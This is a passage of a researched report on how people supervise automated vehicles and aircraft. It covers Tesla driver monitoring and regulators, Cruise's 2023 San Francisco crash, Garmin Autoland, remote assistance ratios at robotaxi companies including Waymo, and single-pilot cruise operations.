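Most carmakers first tried to check drivers' attention through the steering wheel. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019) compared Level 2 systems on sale in about 2017 and found that only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. In the Teslas of the time, a message told drivers to hold the wheel. If they ignored it, the display border began to flash after 2 seconds and the first beeps sounded after 15. After 30 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h covers more than 900 metres, the car began to slow down and locked out automatic steering for the rest of the drive.

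Such warnings change what drivers do with their hands. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers quickly learned to respond, and fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed. But they also did more unrelated things between warnings, because they had learned the timing.

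A camera that tracks the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention and can catch a person reading a phone, but it cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. In the DEKRA experiment, most drivers missed the slow drift despite spending extra time watching the road. Cameras are therefore best at preventing gross neglect like that in Tempe, and only if someone acts on what they record.

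Regular practice improves monitoring as well as skill. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* describes a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people monitored better after the system had temporarily returned a task to them. The timing of manual control also matters. When other researchers switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, the shortest cycles produced the best task performance but also the highest workload. In a driving simulator, people controlled the car better when they got it back at fixed, predictable intervals than when they got it back because they had looked away for too long.

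Airlines can use the same idea by having pilots fly by hand on quiet flights. The FAA encouraged this in a 2013 safety alert and added manual flying to required training. The NTSB expected more hand-flying to help pilots cope with changing situations, but nobody has measured its effect on accidents well. Accidents are too rare for an effect to show quickly. Casner's results suggest that pilots should sometimes switch off the map as well as the autopilot.

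To reduce mode confusion, Sarter and Woods recommended displays that show together what the automation has done, is doing and will do next, and training that explains how the whole system works instead of giving instructions for single tasks. Bainbridge had noticed that a good automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor themselves for unusual movements. She also warned that operators will stop looking at even an excellent display if it almost never shows anything wrong.

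The most direct remedy is to drop the supervisory role. Fewer than about 5 percent of the studies in the 2019 survey recommended this, while around 70 percent or more favoured supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of the surroundings. One team that considered it had filmed people driving a Tesla on Autopilot and seen signs of complacency and over-trust. They argued that a person should keep control of steering or speed, or else have no part in the driving.

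### Tesla and its regulators

Tesla has sold supervised driving to more people than any other carmaker in the United States, so its record is the largest test of these remedies. After the 2016 crash at Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert them when they were not.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's checks might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent alerts and further restrictions. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it described 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision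 or make it less severe. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

Tesla extended driver assistance to city streets under the name Full Self-Driving, which still requires the driver to supervise. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had agreed with a suggestion to stop alerting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel once they had driven more than 10,000 miles with the system. Experience teaches drivers where a system makes mistakes, but research on complacency suggests that it also teaches them to check less, so these drivers could need the alerts more than beginners do.

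In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later, it opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, into Teslas running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese-language copy of a Xinhua news agency report, lists the initial evidence as 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The driver has only a moment to realise that the car will not stop, after watching it stop correctly at hundreds of other lights.

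NHTSA was still opening cases in June 2026, when it began looking into a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, but this does not establish that the system caused the crash. In October, NHTSA was also considering a petition about speeding in school zones, but the petition covered about 1,000 of Tesla's own taxis, not the cars that owners supervise (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). American regulators have so far dealt with owners' supervised driving mainly through investigations and recalls, and have not required proof beforehand that ordinary drivers can do the supervising.

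### Whether supervised automation is safer anyway

None of this proves that supervised automation is worse than people working alone. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* cites a US government survey of 5,471 crashes that attributed the critical reason to the driver in 93 percent of cases. A system that removes most of those errors could save lives even if its supervisor is inattentive, just as the new system in the calculation above still halved the number of uncaught failures.

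The best support for this argument comes from aviation. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen enormously over the decades in which airliners became highly automated. Better engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training also contributed, but it would be hard to argue that autopilots have made flying more dangerous overall. In some experiments, automation also helped when people were busy. Bainbridge described one in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulation, although people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control.

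The 93 percent figure is less persuasive than it looks because crash surveys count drivers' failures but not the crashes they prevented. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that systems work largely because people adapt to situations designers did not foresee. Automation that removes human errors may also remove some of the human actions that prevent crashes, and nobody keeps a comparable count of those.

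The direct evidence for cars is mixed. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, against one per 993,000 miles when its cars were driven without it. But drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and they may take over just when driving becomes difficult. In 2024, the IIHS and a related insurance research body studied partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that it prevented crashes.

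Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. The IIHS found that it cut rear-end crashes by about half. It leaves the driver in charge and acts only when the driver has missed something, so the system monitors continuously while the driver stays in practice. A simulator study in the 2019 survey similarly found that people kept their lane better when automation backed them up than when control passed back and forth between them and the car. A carmaker that wants to show a supervised system is safer should therefore compare it with an attentive driver who has emergency braking, on the same roads and in the same weather, because its customers already have that alternative.

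## Providing a way to stop and a safe state to reach

A supervisor who notices a problem in time still needs a safe way to respond. Most autonomous systems therefore have a stop control, such as a brake pedal, a disconnect switch or a command on a remote operator's screen. Relying on a stop control assumes that the machine can reach a state that is safer than carrying on. A conveyor belt can usually do this by standing still. Whether a car is safer stopped depends on where it stops, and an aircraft in flight has to land to reach such a state.

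### Stopping and making safe

Stopping a machine ends what it is doing, but the machine is in a safe state only when its condition, and that of the people around it, will not get worse if nobody does anything more. In an empty car park, braking to a halt achieves both. If a car brakes to a halt in its lane on an unlit motorway, a lorry may run into it a minute later. To reach a safe state, the car may have to drive another kilometre to a shoulder or an exit, which takes working steering and sensors and a gap in the traffic.

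An autopilot's disconnect switch stops only the autopilot. The aircraft keeps moving at several hundred miles an hour, and somebody has to fly it to a runway. The pilots may still need some automation to do this. Jets with swept wings tend to roll and yaw from side to side, and a device called a yaw damper moves the rudder to suppress the motion. Pilots normally leave it on when they fly by hand, so a switch that turned off all automation could make the aircraft harder to control.

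On the 737 MAX, the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the electric trim that the pilots still needed. Ideally, a stop control disables the faulty function and leaves on whatever keeps the machine stable.

### How a driverless car reaches a minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip safely. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because SAE International's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may still be high.

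The car first has to detect a reason to stop, such as a fault in its own equipment, a collision, the end of its operational design domain or a lost connection. In 2026, several driverless-car companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that their cars often try to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot contact a remote assistant in time. The senator's staff objected that this assumes the car can pull over without the assistant's help.

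The car then has to choose where to stop. Pulling over clears the lane but requires the car to see, steer and find a space, while stopping in the lane takes little more than brakes. In documents filed with a California regulator, Cruise (2024), a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
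|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Switches to a backup and slows gradually, steering clear of places such as junctions |
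| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

This is sensible, because a car that can barely drive should not attempt a complicated manoeuvre. But it also means that a car with a severe fault may be more likely to stop somewhere dangerous.

After a collision, Cruise's cars used a separate test to decide whether to stay where they were or pull over. The software estimated how severe the impact was, which side of the car it was on, and whether the other object was a vehicle. It treated anything else, including objects it could not identify, as a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

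To pull over, the car uses its map to find an acceptable stopping place, drives there, shifts into park and switches on its hazard lights. It also contacts remote staff, and if it cannot drive on, a field crew comes to collect it. Until the crew arrives, the stopped car is an obstacle. Cruise's cars had already blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged the company to design its cars to move out of the way quickly.

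### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both moved off. Moments later, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and fled.

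| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
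| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault in the wheels' rotation and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the published version of its report is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The reports' findings about the pull-over still damage the company, which makes them easier to believe.

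The reports are less convincing about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, about two seconds after the Nissan hit her. It also thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman's criticism starts earlier, when the car accelerated while she was still crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

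What happened next had two main causes. The first was that the software inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked the woman, which it took to be beside the car. She was on the ground, so close to the car that its body hid most of her from the laser sensors, and they could detect only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The second was that the car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact.

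The car was already in that lane, but the map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the car's position and looked for another. If the software had judged the impact correctly, or if the map had been accurate, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so checking the equipment for breakdowns would not have prevented this.

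The software already treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so it did not need to recognise the woman as one, but it still moved off. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because her body had interfered with a wheel. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, it might have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block in search of a place to stop.

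### What the remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona, and nobody was watching this car continuously. The car connected to them within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one assistant saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car moving to the side. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant.

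No remote assistant could have prevented the pull-over, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before pulling over. Once connected, the assistants had perhaps four seconds of slightly delayed video before the car stopped again. Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the car had moved on its own and that the assistants gave input only after the final stop.

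The assistants could still talk to people at the scene through the car. Eight minutes after the crash, emergency crews used this link to ask the assistants to keep the car still while they freed the woman. A bystander had called the emergency services, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had done so. Cruise first classified the crash as a minor collision, based on information from the assistants. Its wider response team did not learn that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 am, when an engineer worked it out from the remote centre's data.

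The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise had failed to disclose it when the two met the day after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes an update to the collision detection software that would have kept the car stationary in this accident.

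### Whether a car should wait after a collision

Koopman wants a broader rule that would make a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision and stay still until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who may be under it. He accepts that this would block more streets.

The choice comes down to two risks. Moving is better than waiting only if:

*q* × *D* < *r* × *S*

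Here *q* is the chance that someone is under or against the car, and *D* is the harm that moving would then do. *r* is the chance that another vehicle hits the car while it waits, and *S* is the harm from that crash.

Suppose a car has hit something it cannot identify, and the chance that a person is trapped under it, *q*, is 1 in 20. On a slow city street, the chance of a second crash during a one-minute wait, *r*, might be 1 in 10,000. Even if that crash would do ten times as much harm as moving the car over a trapped person, waiting is 50 times safer than moving. On a dark motorway, *r* might be 1 in 100, and moving would then be twice as safe as waiting. These figures are invented, but they suggest that no single default suits every road.

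A collision is a reason to stop, but it can also make the choice harder because it may leave a person where the sensors cannot detect them, as it did in San Francisco. Designers should therefore assume that the car will have less information about its surroundings after a crash than before it. If the remote assistant does not answer, a car on a slow street should normally stay where it is.

### When the machine is the fallback for the pilot

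Many small aircraft have only one pilot. If that pilot collapses, the passengers cannot stop the aircraft mid-flight, and usually none of them can land it. An emergency automatic landing system can take over from the pilot, which reverses the usual arrangement of a human standing by to take over from the machine.

The Air Current traces Garmin's Autoland system to an accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its pilots did not respond to air traffic controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed. The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020, on a Piper M600. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), the M600 was the first aircraft approved to land itself if the pilot became incapacitated.

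The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways Autoland can start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can also detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and check whether the pilot responds. It runs the same check after an automatic emergency descent. In both automatic cases, Autoland takes over if the pilot gives no input.

The system then chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, and flies there. It announces its plans by radio so that other aircraft can keep out of the way. Near the runway, it lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touching down, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The aircraft therefore has to fly to an airport and land to reach a safe state, whereas a car may only need to brake.

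Garmin Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed safely.

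Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said the pilots had left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored it and were ready to take over. The operator described the emergency systems as "all-or-nothing", which meant the pilots could not keep some of the automated help and do the rest themselves.

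Autoland nevertheless broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. A nearby pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask, but the tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. It cleared the King Air to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. The landing brought the two people on board to safety but left other pilots waiting for a runway, much as a stopped taxi holds up a street. In *Emergency Autoland*, EASA advises air traffic organisations to plan how their controllers would handle such a landing.

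Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October 2026 that this was still the only recorded real-world activation. One success is weak evidence, since a system that worked only one time in ten would have a 10 percent chance of producing the same result. The flight also did not test whether Autoland can recognise a pilot who has really collapsed. The case for the system therefore rests mainly on its certification tests and on how bad the alternative is. If the only pilot on board is unconscious, even an imperfect automatic landing is much better than none, but if there are two capable pilots, it has to be compared with what they could do themselves.

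### Questions for a designer

Designers should ask who can trigger the stop and who can end it. *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this single-engine turboprop has several Autoland buttons around the cabin, so a passenger can reach one without climbing over an unconscious pilot. Many people should be able to stop a machine, including those outside it who may be in danger. The Cruise car restarted itself without human approval, but whoever restarts a machine needs to know that the danger has passed, so fewer people should be able to restart it than to stop it.

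The stop should still work when communication or power fails. A stop command sent by radio is useless if the radio link has failed, so the machine needs to be able to respond to a lost signal on its own. In heavy lorries, for example, air pressure holds the spring brakes off, so a serious leak applies them. But this can leave a lorry standing on a level crossing, and a whole fleet that stops in response to the same outage can block traffic in a city, as Waymo's cars did during a power cut in San Francisco. An aircraft has to land before it can stop, so it needs backup power and controls that last until then.

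Stopping can also leave a task half done. A car may stop across two lanes or strand its passengers on a fast road, and an AI agent stopped midway may leave only half of a company's files changed. For each stage of the task, the designer should work out what an interruption would leave behind and who would deal with it. Sometimes it is safer to finish the current step first. When an aircraft is about to touch down, for example, completing the landing is usually safer than having the automation switch off.

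A machine should need stronger evidence before taking an action that cannot be undone. Pulling a car forward by 20 feet can usually be reversed by backing up, but if a person is underneath, backing up does not undo the injury and may make it worse. After a collision, the car should therefore have good evidence that nobody is underneath before it moves. Failing to detect anyone is not enough when the car's own body blocks its sensors' view.

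## Deciding how many supervisors are needed and what they can know

A driverless taxi that has stopped safely may still need a person's help to continue. Companies save money only if one person can help many cars, so they employ far fewer remote assistants than they have cars. This works if the cars seldom need help and do not all need it at once. The assistant must also understand a scene they have just joined well enough to answer correctly.

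### How a car gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. The exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close, and Waymo's system passes it to a free assistant with certification for that kind of request.
2. The assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected. They can also rewind the video.
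3. The assistant answers. Depending on the problem, they can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
4. The car checks the advice against its latest sensor readings, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a car in another city.

The car goes on working on the problem while it waits, and often solves it before anyone answers.

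A remote driver can control only one car at a time and needs uninterrupted video, because any delay in the video also delays their braking. A remote assistant can move to another car within seconds, so a fleet needs fewer assistants than drivers.

Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of accidents. A Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The assistant had time to do this properly, but Cruise's assistants did not before their car pulled over.

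### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven American companies. The replies, published with that of Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless lorries, describe what each company's remote staff may do. Markey's office obtained further figures on delays by asking follow-up questions.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
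|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest others | 100 to 140 (500 at worst) |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it | Not given |
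| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 at worst |

Tesla is the exception in letting its staff take direct control of a car, which they can do when it is stationary or barely moving and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla wrote that this lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had used the tool only in training.

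At 30 mph, a car travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and a little over 3 metres in 250. Markey's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledged that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. They criticised Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, partly because of the longer delay. But the extra tenth of a second matters little if the car is standing still and the assistant needs several seconds to look and reply. The assistant's knowledge of local traffic rules matters more. Waymo's overseas staff hold Philippine driving licences, and the company says it trains them in the rules of the places where its cars drive.

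All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo, in its letter, called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number was not material to judging its software, since the cars resolve most requests by themselves. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote contacts in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. This suggests that the software has improved at getting around obstacles, but without the total number of contacts, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars need less help overall.

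The companies argue that safety does not depend on the assistant, because the vehicle stays in control and can reject bad advice. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe even if no assistant answers. Waymo pointed to a video in which an assistant suggested a path and the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo tests this ability with every software release, and the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025.

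Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that a car can be "in charge" of the driving without doing all of it. He argues that a person who tells the car what colour a traffic light is does part of the driving. The cyclist video does not refute this objection. The car could reject the path because its own sensors had detected the cyclist, but it has much less to check an answer against when it asks about something its sensors could not settle.

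### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo's school-bus recall, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. The bus was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

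The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

The car had already done the right thing before it queried the human assistant, whose answer made the outcome worse. Markey's staff asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the assistant an outdated picture. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems likely to explain the mistake, because the assistant was working in the United States, where Waymo requires a licence, and the stop arms were out both before and after the answer. The NTSB is still investigating why the assistant answered wrongly.

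The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so it was unclear which part the "No" referred to. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have delayed the car until the bus left. A designer could separate the questions and require a second assistant to agree before the car passes a bus, or have the car wait.

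Assistants also start with very little context. Bainbridge's plant operators could come in early to get a feel for the process, but a remote assistant is connected to a car on an unfamiliar street and expected to answer within seconds. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time. Measuring speed is reasonable when a car is blocking a lane, but it could discourage an assistant from rewinding the video to check.

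One mistake is not enough to calculate an error rate, and Waymo has not published the total number of requests. But even very reliable people will make mistakes at this scale. If 3,000 cars each asked one question an hour for 15 hours a day, and assistants answered only one in 10,000 wrongly, they would still give four or five wrong answers a day. Either the cars would have to catch those errors, or they would have to ask only questions where a wrong answer does little harm.

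### One assistant for 43 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for about 43 cars. If every car sent a request at once and each request took a minute, the assistants would need about 43 minutes to clear them all, and the average car would wait more than 20 minutes.

This is only a rough guide. Some cars are always parked or charging, and Waymo says a typical contact lasts only seconds. But not every assistant is certified for every kind of request, and the 70 include the team that handles collisions. The fleet had also grown to nearly 4,000 cars by August (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). With the same 70 people on duty, the ratio would be one to 57.

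Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a standard estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can handle:

*N* = 1 + *T* / *C*

*T* is how long a machine can be left alone before it needs attention, and *C* is how long each contact takes. If a car can run for 30 minutes between requests and each contact takes one minute, an assistant can handle 31 cars, helping one while the other 30 drive on. For one assistant to handle 43 cars with one-minute contacts, each car must run for at least 42 minutes between requests. With ten-second contacts, seven minutes would be enough.

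So the companies have withheld the most important number. To judge whether there are enough assistants for the number of cars, an outsider also needs to know how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive neatly one after another. In practice they come at random, but a large pool of assistants can handle this. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help about once an hour, independently, and each request takes about a minute. On average 50 of the 70 assistants would be busy, and by standard queueing theory only about 1 request in 200 would have to wait.

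Now suppose something makes every car request help twice as often. The service, which had been almost perfect, would fail badly, because about 100 requests a minute would arrive and the assistants could answer only 70. The queue would grow by nearly 30 cars a minute at first, and after ten minutes more than 200 cars would be waiting.

The reassuring result for an ordinary day depends on failures not coming all at once. A fleet of driverless taxis is especially prone to common-cause failures, because one event can affect many cars that share the same software and streets.

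### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars may also send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

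This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but hundreds of them requested confirmation at once and a backlog built up. Although the check made each car a little safer, some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews removed at least two. One ambulance was held up for 40 minutes. Stalled cars also got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut.

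If 70 assistants had been on duty that day, they would have needed about 21 minutes to answer 1,500 simultaneous requests at a minute each. Some actual delays were longer. SFCTA reported that city officials once waited almost an hour for a response from Waymo, whose emergency hotline and remote assistance were both overloaded. The power cut also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it could weaken the connection to remote assistants when more cars needed their help.

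Extra staff alone might not have been enough. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case and sends each question to whoever is available. Spare control rooms would not have solved the problem either. Waymo has four centres and can transfer work if one fails, but that day demand exceeded their combined capacity.

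Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo eventually paused it, telling cars to pull over and park and bringing them back to depots in waves. An earlier pause would have kept more cars out of the queue, but those already waiting at junctions would still have needed help.

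Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests. It also promised better emergency procedures and told a city hearing in March 2026 that it now sorted problems by urgency. Fewer requests should shorten queues, but the cars also lose a check that Waymo once thought worth having. Judging that trade-off requires knowing how often assistants had stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark junction, which Waymo has not published.

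At the same hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, or to say when it would have enough capacity for faster responses. It had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier, but these do not show how many people could have helped San Francisco during the power cut.

As a more general safeguard, Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of taxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Zoox therefore treats the number of available supervisors as a limit on fleet size. To handle sudden events, the company would need to keep some assistants free at all times, because cars are slow to take out of service once they are stuck.

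### The Fourth of July

The next large disruption came on a date known in advance, 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. As they left, Waymo cars blocked junctions, and Small reports that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of cars stalled in the gridlock and several ran out of battery.

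San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, described the evening in a letter to the state, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He wrote that the cars struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks, then stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. More than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the show. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the football World Cup.

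Neither account shows that the remote assistants were overloaded, as they had been in December. Remote advice cannot free a car from a solid jam or recharge an empty battery. The crowd was still a common cause, because it stopped many cars in the same place. The shortage may instead have been of staff on the street who could tow or move the cars.

The head of the city's firefighters' union told KQED that Waymo cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the first can't handle a situation, the rest get stuck behind it. A company could limit how many of its cars enter an area during a large event, or keep them out, as Waymo did with flooded roads. Lurie wanted companies to prove before deployment that their cars could handle large crowds and changing traffic. A bill introduced after the two disruptions would require emergency response plans and a 24-hour hotline for officials, according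 to KQED. A hotline would help the fire service only if the company had enough people to answer it and move the cars.

### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Airlines have considered a much smaller cut in supervision, from two pilots to one, for part of a long flight. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone in cruise for two hours or more while the other sleeps, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long routes. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

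EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether the new arrangement could be as safe as the present one. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry, earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments. Researchers studied fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, in an Airbus A320 simulator. They used an A350 simulator to study how pilots coped alone with normal flight and with failures. The solo periods lasted 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up, recover and hear a briefing.

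In the A320 experiment, the pilots flying had a comfortable workload but reported being bored throughout, and 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Under this arrangement, the pilot flying could therefore fall asleep by accident during the other pilot's planned sleep, with nobody awake to notice.

A pilot woken from sleep is also slow to help, since earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 crews dealt with an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as without one. This is only mildly reassuring, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also found it hard to work together again. In the A350 experiment, most participants struggled to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions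 for a fixed time, and thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit out an emergency.

Some emergencies would leave no time to recover. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

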